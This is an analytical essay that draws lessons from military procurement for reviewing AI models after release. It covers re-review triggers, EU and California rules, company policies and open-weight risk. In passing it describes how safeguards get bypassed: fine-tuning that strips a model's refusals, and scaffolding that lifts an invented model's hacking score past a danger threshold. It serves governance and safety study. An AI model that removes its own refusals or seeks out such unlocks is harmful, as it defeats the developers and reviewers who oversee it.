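In March 2026 Britain ordered 23 medium helicopters from Leonardo for £989 million. The Ministry of Defence's *Provision of New Medium Helicopter and Support Contract* (2026) states that they will come fitted for, but not with, "specialist Mission Role Equipment". They will have the wiring to accept this equipment, so that crews can carry different items for different tasks (UK Defence Journal, 2026). The 91-month contract includes Leonardo's work on integrating the equipment, so the ministry has settled who will do the later work. Its public notice does not list the equipment or give a date for fitting it.

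The Ministry of Defence's *New Medium Helicopter contract reference 702091450* (2022) described plans for up to 44 helicopters of one type, replacing several older types, for between £900 million and £1.2 billion. Four years later, the ministry bought about half as many for a price within that range. Equipment left for a future budget is exposed to the same pressure. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found in *Defence capabilities* (2020) that the ministry had delayed some upgrades to pay for other priorities.

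The Royal Navy's six Type 45 destroyers show how long it can take to install the weapon later. Each had 48 missile cells and space for more. In 2021 the government ordered a £500 million missile upgrade, announced in *£500m firepower upgrade for Type 45 destroyers*. Part of the money was to install 24 Sea Ceptor air defence missiles in the spare space. HMS Defender is getting them first, during a refit that also replaces much of its propulsion system. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the installation would be complete by late summer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *British warship set for huge firepower upgrade this summer* (2026). The Royal Navy (2021) expected to finish all six ships by winter 2032, about 19 years after the last of them entered service.

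One advantage of the delay was that a newer weapon became available. Sea Ceptor first entered service in 2018, on older frigates, so nobody could have installed it when the destroyers were new. It did not exist when the destroyers were designed, but the designers had left enough room for it.

Adding a weapon is harder if the government chooses it after building has started. Babcock won a £1.25 billion fixed-price contract for five Type 31 frigates in 2019, according to Janes (2026). In 2023, with the first two under construction, the government decided that the class should carry the Mk 41, an American launcher that can fire many kinds of missile. Allison reports in *VLS timeline on new British warships yet to be confirmed* that the frigates will enter service without it and that Babcock will install it in the early 2030s. In May 2026 a minister declined to say when the launchers would be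 ready for use.

A buyer that puts off a decision can easily end up with only one possible supplier. The original contract for the Type 31 ships had no option for adding capability later, because their specification was still immature. The Ministry of Defence's *Provision of Type 31 Capability Insertion Phase* (2023) therefore proposed a separate £55 million contract. The ministry gave it to Babcock without a competition, arguing that only the shipbuilder had the necessary knowledge.

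In May 2026 Babcock also took a £140 million charge for extra work on the first two frigates, which brought its losses on the contract to more than £300 million. Allison links the charge to design changes that make room for the Mk 41. The UK Defence Journal's *Babcock raises Type 31 frigate cost estimate after outfit* (2026) reports that Babcock blamed design changes and out-of-sequence building work. Babcock did not tell Naval Technology which design changes it meant. The launcher probably accounts for some of the cost, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

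### Acceptance from the contractor and acceptance into service

A ship can pass its builder's tests without being ready to fight. The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) describes how Britain traditionally handled this with two separate decisions. At "acceptance off-contract", the ministry's purchasing staff decided whether tests and trials had shown that the product met the contract. At "acceptance into service", the armed forces decided whether it met their needs. They explored the limits of its performance in more detail and checked that it was safe and that they could maintain it.

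A frigate without its launcher can properly pass the first stage if the contract required only the space, power and structural strength to carry one. The second stage concerns what a crew can do with the frigate as it stands. Even at that stage, some of the intended capability may be missing because the crew still needs training or the ship does not yet work with other systems.

The auditors surveyed 43 projects that the ministry had accepted from contractors between 1993 and 1998. Only 40 per cent fully met the forces' requirements at that point. Most needed more trials before entering service, and 40 per cent of those trials revealed further problems. In a third of the projects, the tests in the contract did not fully reflect what the forces had asked for. The Challenger 2 tank, for example, passed the production test in its contract and then failed the ministry's own reliability trial.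 The ministry concluded that it could not reject the tanks for unreliability, because they had passed the test it had agreed to.

The choice of tester also affected the results. Test pilots found nothing wrong with the autopilot of a new Sea King rescue helicopter, but they had usually kept the seat in a middle position. Ordinary crews moved it fully forward and up to see out better, which made them more likely to knock the controls and switch off the autopilot by accident. The manufacturer had to move the control stick.

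British defence projects now have two milestones. A project reaches initial operating capability when the forces can usefully deploy the equipment at some minimum level, and full operating capability when it provides everything it was meant to. In 2020 the National Audit Office found that the Ministry of Defence's guidance let officials declare a milestone before the equipment had met all the criteria. In the eight projects it examined closely, the most common justification for doing so was that progress was "good enough". The official responsible for the Type 45 destroyers reported that when the ministry declared them in service, it was unclear what they could do, because no single document had set out what they should be able to do by then.

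The United States also separates the two kinds of test. Developmental tests measure a system against its specification. In the operational tests that follow, ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions, under a plan approved by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A major weapons programme normally has to finish its first operational tests before full-rate production.

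### Testing what arrives later

New equipment needs its own tests after installation. The Royal Navy does much of this work in a "capability insertion period", between accepting a vessel from the builder and declaring initial operating capability. The Type 31 contract covers both installing and testing the added equipment.

British military aircraft need a certificate called a Release to Service. It defines the aircraft's build standard, lists limits on its use, and names any modifications the aircraft must have before it does a particular task. A large enough change to an aircraft can mean it needs a new certificate. In the early 1990s Boeing upgraded 32 of the Royal Air Force's Chinook helicopters with new transmissions, hydraulics, electrical systems and computer-controlled engines. The ministry treated the result as a new type of aircraft, the Mk 2, which needed its own certificate.

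The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down hired a specialist company to check the engine software line by line. After checking 18 per cent of the code, the company had found 21 anomalies in the most serious category, where it expected few or none. It stopped because the way the code was written made a full check by this method impractical. The company responsible for the design reviewed the anomalies and judged that none made the aircraft unsafe. But in October 1993 Boscombe Down declined to recommend release and advised rewriting the software.

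The ministry put the helicopter into service but limited its total weight to 18,000 kilograms. At that weight a Chinook can fly normally on one engine, so it could survive a software fault in the other. The limit meant it could carry about a quarter less than required. The ministry relaxed the limit in 1994 and removed it in 1998, after the manufacturer had improved the software. The auditors thought the upgrade had gone well because it was on time and below budget. But in June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Nobody has established the cause, and the decision to release the helicopter with unverified software remains controversial.

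### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Ministry of Defence could not test the complete new sonar system for Britain's Trident submarines at sea before fixing the design. It tested some parts at sea and relied on a land facility and a factory demonstration for the rest. The ministry later accepted that this had contributed to faults in the complete system, which received final acceptance nearly five years late.

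The US Navy faced this problem across a whole fleet with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast vessel for coastal waters. The ship came in two designs, the Freedom and the Independence. The Navy planned three exchangeable "mission packages" of weapons, sensors, vehicles and specialist crew, one each for fighting small boats, hunting mines and hunting submarines. It hoped to swap them in a few days, so that one ship could do all three jobs at different times. Since a package might work on one design but not the other, the Navy had to test the combinations as well as the ships and packages separately.

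The Pentagon's test office reported on these trials. In 2014 USS Fort Worth, a Freedom ship with an early version of the small-boat package, defeated a few fast attack boats under conditions the Navy had made easier than its original requirement. In 2015 USS Coronado, an Independence ship, tried the same version of the package in three mock attacks. In two of them, at least one boat got closer than the distance at which the ship was supposed to stop it. The ships also had different crews and trials, so the design may not explain the whole difference, but the Fort Worth result was no substitute for testing Coronado.

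The mine-hunting package did much worse. It relied on an unmanned, partly submerged vehicle that towed a sonar. In 2015 the test office calculated that the system ran for about 19 hours between serious failures, compared with a requirement of 75. If failures come at random at a constant rate, the chance of getting through a time t without one is

e^(−t/M)

where M is the average time between failures. For a 24-hour search, that gives about 28 per cent with the reliability the testers measured and 73 per cent with the reliability the Navy wanted. The crew also had trouble launching the vehicle from the ship, recovering it and staying in contact with it, which tests of the vehicle alone could not fully have explored. The office concluded in 2016 that a ship with this package would not be effective in combat.

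The Navy cancelled the vehicle that year and developed a replacement. It also largely gave up on swapping packages and decided to assign each ship to one type of mission. The new mine-hunting package went through operational tests on USS Cincinnati in 2022 and reached initial operating capability in March 2023, more than 14 years after the first Littoral Combat Ship entered service. By then the Navy had retired USS Independence, on which it had tested the original package. It abandoned the submarine-hunting package in 2022 without putting it into service.

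### The Mk 41 launchers at Aegis Ashore sites

A navy can inspect its own ships to find out what is missing, but outsiders usually can't, and they may not believe what the owner tells them. The United States has built two land-based Aegis Ashore missile defence sites, at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland. They fire SM-3 interceptors from launchers derived from the Mk 41. On ships, the Mk 41 also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can hit land targets more than 1,000 kilometres away.

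From 1987 to 2019 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, or launchers for them. It exempted missiles built only to intercept objects in the air or in space. Russia argued that Deveselu broke the treaty, because a launcher that could fire Tomahawks at sea could also fire them on land.

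The State Department replied in 2017 that the site had no such ability. It said the launcher shared some structural parts with the naval Mk 41 but was a different system, without the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed for Tomahawks. It added that American agreements with Romania and Poland described the sites as defensive. The launcher's size could not show whether it was able to fire Tomahawks, because on ships the SM-3 and the Tomahawk use the same 25-foot version of the Mk 41, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vertical Launch Systems Evolve*. The American case therefore depended on equipment and software that Russian officials could not examine.

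Under the treaty, once a country had tested a launcher with a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as banned. The legal argument therefore depended on whether the launcher at Deveselu was the same type as one that had fired a Tomahawk from land. While the treaty was in force, the United States said it had never carried out such a test.

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on a trailer in California. President Putin said this proved Russia's claim that the launchers in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawks, and that they would need only new software to do so. The Pentagon answered that the test launcher was not the Aegis Ashore system used at those sites. The test showed that a Mk 41 could launch a Tomahawk from land, but not how much work it would take to convert the Romanian site at Deveselu.

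Both governments could have been right about the hardware, because the United States was describing the configuration it had installed and Russia was describing what the platform could become. They disagreed about the cost and speed of the change, which neither had published in a form the other could check. In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and nothing came of the offer. Inspectors could have confirmed that no Tomahawks were there on the day of a visit, but they would have needed to study the software and wiring to estimate how quickly the United States could add them.

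### What an AI reviewer can borrow

The Littoral Combat Ship is a reason to test an AI model both alone and with the software that people are likely to attach to it. But a reviewer can't test every combination. The Navy had six to consider, from two hulls and three mission packages, while ten optional enhancements to an AI model give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The reviewer has to choose a few of the strongest and most likely combinations, and will sometimes choose badly.

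The Release to Service is a useful template for records. An equivalent for an AI model would identify the exact weights, safeguards, hidden instructions and tools that the reviewers tested, state any limits on use, and log every later change. Without such a record, people can lose track of what a result applies to, as British officials did with the Type 45. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch, so even a short gap in the log could matter. The developer can keep such a log for a hosted model, but not for copies of an open-weight model, because it doesn't know what users have done to them.

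A reviewer could also follow the example of the Chinook's weight limit and allow a restricted release until someone has checked the uncertain part. This would work better for a hosted service, because its developer can enforce the restrictions on every request.

Defence procurement is a poor guide to finding unknown abilities in AI systems. The Royal Navy wants the Sea Ceptor missile system, knows its range and size, and decides when each destroyer docks to have it fitted. An AI reviewer may not know what ability will appear or who will unlock it. A customer may unlock an ability by writing new software without telling the developer, and that ability may be usable the same day.

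Acceptance trials are meant to show that equipment works, so when the mine-hunting vehicle broke down, the Navy had good reason not to rely on it. But when an AI model fails a hacking test, the reviewer still has to find out whether a better set-up would have succeeded.

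## When a change after release requires a new review

A log can record every change to a released model, but someone still has to decide which changes are serious enough to test the model again. A developer may adjust a popular model every few days, too often to repeat the full review each time. Rules usually name a trigger, an event or measurement that makes a new review necessary.

Two hypothetical changes to the same model help compare the triggers. The model has 100 billion weights, its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, and anyone can download it. One company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing questions about hacking. Another company leaves the weights alone and writes software that lets the model run code, keep notes and retry. The developer has set the danger threshold on its hacking test at 40 per cent.

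| Invented version | Training computation added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 10% |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | 6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 30% |
| As released, in the new software | None | 25% |
| Fine-tuned, in the new software | 6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 50% |

### Computation spent on the change

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of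 the computation used to train the original model.

The guidelines estimate training computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. That gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the invented model, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 4 × 10²⁴. The fine-tune used about one 670,000th of the threshold amount. On the guidelines' assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, the fine-tune would take about three and a half chip-hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 2.2 million. The new software adds no training computation. Neither company becomes a provider, although together their changes take the model past the danger threshold.

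Much heavier fine-tuning would also fall below the threshold. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models would have needed about 600 times as many tokens to reach a third of the original training compute.

The European Commission (2025) chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computation. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This reasoning implies that the original provider should foresee smaller modifications and include them in its risk assessment. The threshold therefore determines who has the duty to assess a modification, and falling below it does not establish that the modification is harmless. If the model has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate the computation used to train the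 original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, and it may change the test as the technology develops. Anyone whose modification meets it needs to document only their own changes, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but they also take on the further duties for systemic-risk models if the original model was classed as one. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

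Lowering the threshold would not help much. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that a computation trigger for modifiers might start at 10 per cent of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. With the EU's figure of 10²⁵, that would still be about 170,000 times more than the invented fine-tune used. A threshold low enough to catch the removal of refusals would also catch a huge number of harmless fine-tunes, and it would still miss the software. Computation is a better trigger for long runs of further training, because a company knows the amount in advance and can plan for it.

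The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computation the training used, and the provider must keep assessing its risks. With a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear which company is making the modification. The Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

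In sensitive areas such as recruitment and policing, putting an AI system to a new use can also bring new duties under the Act, even if the model is unchanged. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this rule is hard to apply to general-purpose systems, because their intended purpose may be unclear. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and systems already in service by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly.

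### Measured gains in capability

Another approach is to test the model before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, examines ways to do this. A tester can compare the model's scores across a range of abilities or its answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the total score, since a model may get the same number of questions right as before but not the same ones.

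Suppose a gain of 10 points requires a new review. Both invented changes qualify when compared with the released version's 10 per cent. But a careful developer would also have tested the model without its refusals before release and recorded 30 per cent. If the developer based its decision on that score, the fine-tune needs no new review, because it doesn't raise the score. The new software does need one, because it raises the score without refusals to 50 per cent. The tester has to run it on the version without refusals to find this gain, because with the refusals in place it scores only 25 per cent, which is below the 30 per cent already recorded.

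Williams and colleagues consider capability gain a good indicator of some risks, but note that nobody can measure it until after the change. Somebody also has to run the test, but the two companies in the example may have no suitable hacking test, and the developer may never see what they have built.

### New tools, wider access and removed safeguards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a broader set of triggers. Signing is voluntary but gives providers a recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory writes a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has seriously undermined that explanation. Examples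 include further training, additional tools, more computation when the model runs, and new ways of building the model into other software.

A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish a full reassessment before offering the changed version. If a developer added the invented software to its own product, it would have to consider whether the gain was large enough to require a reassessment, even though the change used no training computation. This rule covers much more than the one-third test, but it relies on the developer to judge which changes matter.

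A new review also depends on the developer finding out about the change. Signatories must monitor their models after release, and a developer that hosts a model can see some of what customers do with it. When a customer downloads the weights and writes the software privately, the developer can't monitor that use and can at most try similar software itself.

A rule that requires a new review when a safeguard is removed would cover the hypothetical fine-tune, however little computation it used. It would not cover the software, which leaves the refusals in place. It could also miss fine-tuning on harmless examples that accidentally weakens refusals, because the person doing it might not notice.

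Developers also strengthen safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier. Requiring a full review for every change would delay repairs and leave users exposed to the old weakness for longer. The code largely avoids this, because an improvement does not normally undermine the case for releasing the model. But even a repair needs a quick test, since a new classifier can block one technique and let another through.

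### Dates and incidents

Reviews on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody reported, including small ones that add up over time. Under the European Commission's code, signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviour and means of acting have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already judged safe.

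A change made at a random point in a six-month review cycle waits three months on average for the next review. Both invented companies could do a lot of harm in that time. The exception for unchanged models is also risky for open weights, because outsiders' methods can improve while the developer's copy stays the same. The code partly addresses this risk with a separate requirement to update when new developments show that the earlier assessment was seriously inaccurate.

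An incident can reveal an unlock that no other trigger caught, but often only after someone has been harmed. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. They have ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, are also grounds for updating the risk report.

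It may be hard to tell whether a modification contributed to an incident. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of harm from modified models, and suggest that this is partly because causation is hard to prove. If someone attacks a company with a private copy of the invented model, investigators may see only the attack. A developer can look for weaknesses before an incident. Anthropic, for example, set up a programme for researchers to report possible bypasses of Fable 5 and a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock.

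### California's rule on modified models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers it covers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to wait for approval before release.

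SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so developers can include changes that would fall below a computation threshold, but they can also choose a lenient test. Two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether it requires a new report.

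Computation still determines which models and developers the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model with 6 × 10¹⁸ operations does not become a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to publish anything under this rule. The law is unclear about scaffolding, since a developer could argue that new software around unchanged weights does not modify the model.

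Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### What companies have promised

Early company policies set numerical triggers for new tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective computation doubled. Effective computation is the amount of training computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

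Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Its May 2025 version required a full assessment when a model's performance on risk-related tests had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The hypothetical fine-tune could easily fail to meet the first condition, but the second would eventually lead the company to try both kinds of change.

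Under the policy that replaced this rule in February 2026, Anthropic planned to produce risk reports every three to six months and to do further analysis when it released a significantly more capable model. A report can cover many models and safeguards together, so it may reveal dangerous combinations that separate reviews would miss. But "significantly more capable" is harder for an outsider to check than a fourfold increase, and a customer's new software would not necessarily prompt any analysis before the next report.

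Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, changes in how the company offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features, require new work if the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. This trigger suits latent capabilities much better than a doubling of computation does, because releasing the weights can make new attacks possible without any further training. It also leaves OpenAI to decide when a report no longer applies.

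### The American pre-release access framework

The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had not published the framework by early November, so the public doesn't know whether an update to a released model counts as a new release, or whether a developer must notify the government when it adds a tool, opens a fine-tuning service or relaxes a filter.

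Anthropic's promises to get Fable 5 back on sale give some idea of what such an arrangement might cover. Its offer of early access has a capability trigger and refers to models, so it would not clearly cover new software for a model already on sale. Its promise to report significant bypasses adds a separate trigger.

A bypass led to new government tests of Fable 5's safeguards after the June 2026 directive. But export controls on one model are a drastic way to start a new review, and a single case does not establish what the government expects for routine updates.

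### Who should be responsible for a modified model

Even a well-chosen trigger achieves little if nobody has a duty to act on it. Williams and colleagues compare three ways of assigning responsibility, and governments could combine them. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by adding scaffolding. There are a great many downstream developers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified from others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

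One option is to regulate the modifiers directly. They know what they changed, and a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. Even a duty to register would help officials learn who is modifying models and how. But compliance could drive small companies out of the market, and officials might struggle to supervise so many modifiers. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to recognise a danger, especially if it can access the model only through a programming interface.

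The original developers are fewer and generally have more money and expertise. A government could require them to screen customers, restrict and monitor fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin for likely modifications. Several developers already do some of this. But a developer can't foresee every modification, and the threat of penalties could lead it to forbid useful ones or keep conversations for longer than customers would like. A company could also try to avoid the rules by setting up a separate subsidiary to do the risky fine-tuning. Many of the controls are impractical for open weights, so they would do little about either company in the invented example.

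Governments could instead rely on voluntary guidance and on liability, under which people harmed by a modified model could sue for negligence. Guidance is quick to issue and lets officials try out requirements before making them compulsory. Liability can cover dangers that nobody thought to write into a rule. However, small developers may ignore the guidance, and a victim may be unable to prove which company was careless. Suing afterwards is also a weak remedy for a catastrophe if the company could never afford to pay for the damage.

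Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now. They also recommend that any regulation of original developers require those developers to consider modifications. If the danger remained unacceptable, they would add duties for some modifiers. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the change created an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

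This proposal would cover the invented fine-tune, because the company removed the refusals on purpose. It would cover the software only if the company had reason to think the gain was dangerous, for instance because the original developer had warned about that kind of tool. The proposal is stronger than the one-third test in this respect, but it relies more on the modifier's judgement. It also exempts cases in which the original developer has shown that the model would be safe even without its safeguards.

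Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for instance by adding winglets to save fuel, must get a supplemental type certificate, which requires testing how the new part affects the whole aircraft. Changes with no appreciable effect on things like weight, strength or reliability get a lighter review, while a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new type certificate.

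A change is better classified by its effect than by the money or effort it takes. A cheap alteration to an aircraft's flight controls can need more scrutiny than an expensive new cabin, just as a few hours of fine-tuning can matter more than a long run of further training in a harmless subject. The comparison with aviation is weaker for enforcement. Aviation authorities know where to find an airline and can ground its aircraft, but regulators have no equivalent power over an anonymous person running a modified model on a private computer. Someone who removes a model's refusals to commit a crime is also unlikely to register the change, so the developer of an open-weight model has to assess that modification before release.

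## Reviewing the model or reviewing the configuration

The first review of a product can cover either the product as supplied (a configuration review) or everything people could make it do with a stated amount of effort (a platform review). Anyone deciding when to review the product again has to choose between these first. The choice also determines whether the hypothetical model whose score rose from 10 to 50 per cent passes.

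### The case for reviewing the configuration

Much of this case comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which argues that whether a model's output does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary message asking someone to click a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input, so a developer could prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. Someone making a biological weapon would similarly ask mostly general questions about biology. The paper makes an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

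The argument has roots in older engineering. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the safety researcher Leveson's principle that safety is a property of a whole system, never of a single component. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of an app that can only label a photograph "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The model inside might be excellent at hacking, but the app's users could never get it to hack anything. A platform review that ignored who could reach the model would give this app the same rating as a hacking tool built on the same weights.

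Most people also never use a model's full potential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. A restriction aimed at those attackers affects everyone else too. In July 2026 many companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights let organisations keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and use cheap, specialised models for ordinary tasks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power.

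Restrictions may not gain much time either. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, for instance by testing the security of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, but they take time to put in place. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions on access might help in the short run.

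Configuration reviews often have to rely on safeguards, and the phishing example also counts against this. A filter that reads only the request has no more information about the web page than the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A configuration review covers only part of the context they consider important.

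The review must also test the working product. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn against treating a system's written instructions as the main evidence that it is safe, because the system may not perform as intended. Singapore's AI safety institute advises evaluators to use tests that match the system's purpose and reflect how people use it. Such tests are good at finding problems in ordinary use but may miss what a determined attacker would do.

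### The case for reviewing the model

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within two months. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), he agreed that some protections belong in the surrounding system but argued that others belong in the model, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Open-weight models provide the clearest support for his argument. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are, so the configuration they use may differ from the one reviewers tested.

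Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the companies' letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposed a ban on open models but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He worried more about open models mainly because developers can't easily apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and can't withdraw the weights. The signatories had argued that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions case by case.

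Each position suits its supporters commercially, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones. But OpenAI signed the letter, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned in August that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would make the threat grow much faster.

Theft is another reason to test the model without its safeguards, since a thief would get the weights without the filters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes theft among its reasons for governments to oversee frontier models. But someone can steal a model whether or not customers are using it, so the risk of theft is a better argument for guarding the weights than for refusing to let the developer sell access.

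GLM-5.2's successor shows how much further training can improve a released model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and attributed every gain to post-training on the same base model. According to Z.ai figures reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding known security flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8, but was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4 per cent against 78.0. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a well-equipped outsider might have made similar improvements. It is unclear how many could have done so, because Z.ai had built controlled environments in which the model practised hacking (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A review of GLM-5.2 as supplied would still have missed the possibility of such improvements.

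The phishing example has also become less representative of what models can do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to warn early of a model that could automate a complex attack from start to finish. By December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network unaided. A model that carries out most of an attack has far more of the context than one that writes a single email. But that context may still not show whether the network's owner agreed to the attack, because a hired security tester and a criminal can make the same request. Checking who the customer is would help, and that check is part of the configuration.

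In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize both rules based on models and rules based on uses. Rules on models usually apply above a certain amount of training computation, but OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding even though it was almost certainly below the usual threshold. Rules on uses can burden every business that adopts AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research. Their approach would settle which companies need a review, but reviewers would still have to choose which version of a product to test. It would also miss a small company that makes a dangerous change to a downloaded model.

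### Four questions for choosing a review

Whether a configuration review is enough depends on who can unlock the model, what resources they would need, whether the developer would notice, and whether the developer could then withdraw access. A reviewer can work through these questions in order.

The reviewer starts by listing the groups who could change the product. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests describing each by its technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For each group, the reviewer estimates the resources needed to reach the danger threshold. If no group has those resources, the reviewer can approve the product as supplied.

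If some group has the resources to unlock a capability, the reviewer compares how long the developer would take to notice the unlocking and cut off access with how long the group would need to do serious harm. A configuration review is enough if the developer would reliably be faster and someone has tested this. Otherwise, the reviewer should judge the product by its attainable capability for that group.

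| Release | Who can unlock it, and at what cost | Would the developer notice? | Can it withdraw access? | Review needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the skill and hardware, often cheaply | Rarely | No | Platform |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Any customer of the service, for the price of a training job | Yes, if it retests each copy | Yes | Configuration if it retests, otherwise platform within the service's limits |
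| Hosted, with access tiers | Approved customers at no cost, others by finding a bypass | Sometimes | Yes | Configuration, separately for each tier |
| Agent with new tools | Whoever connects the tools, often in an afternoon | Only in part | Yes, but it can't undo past actions | Configuration, repeated with the tools |

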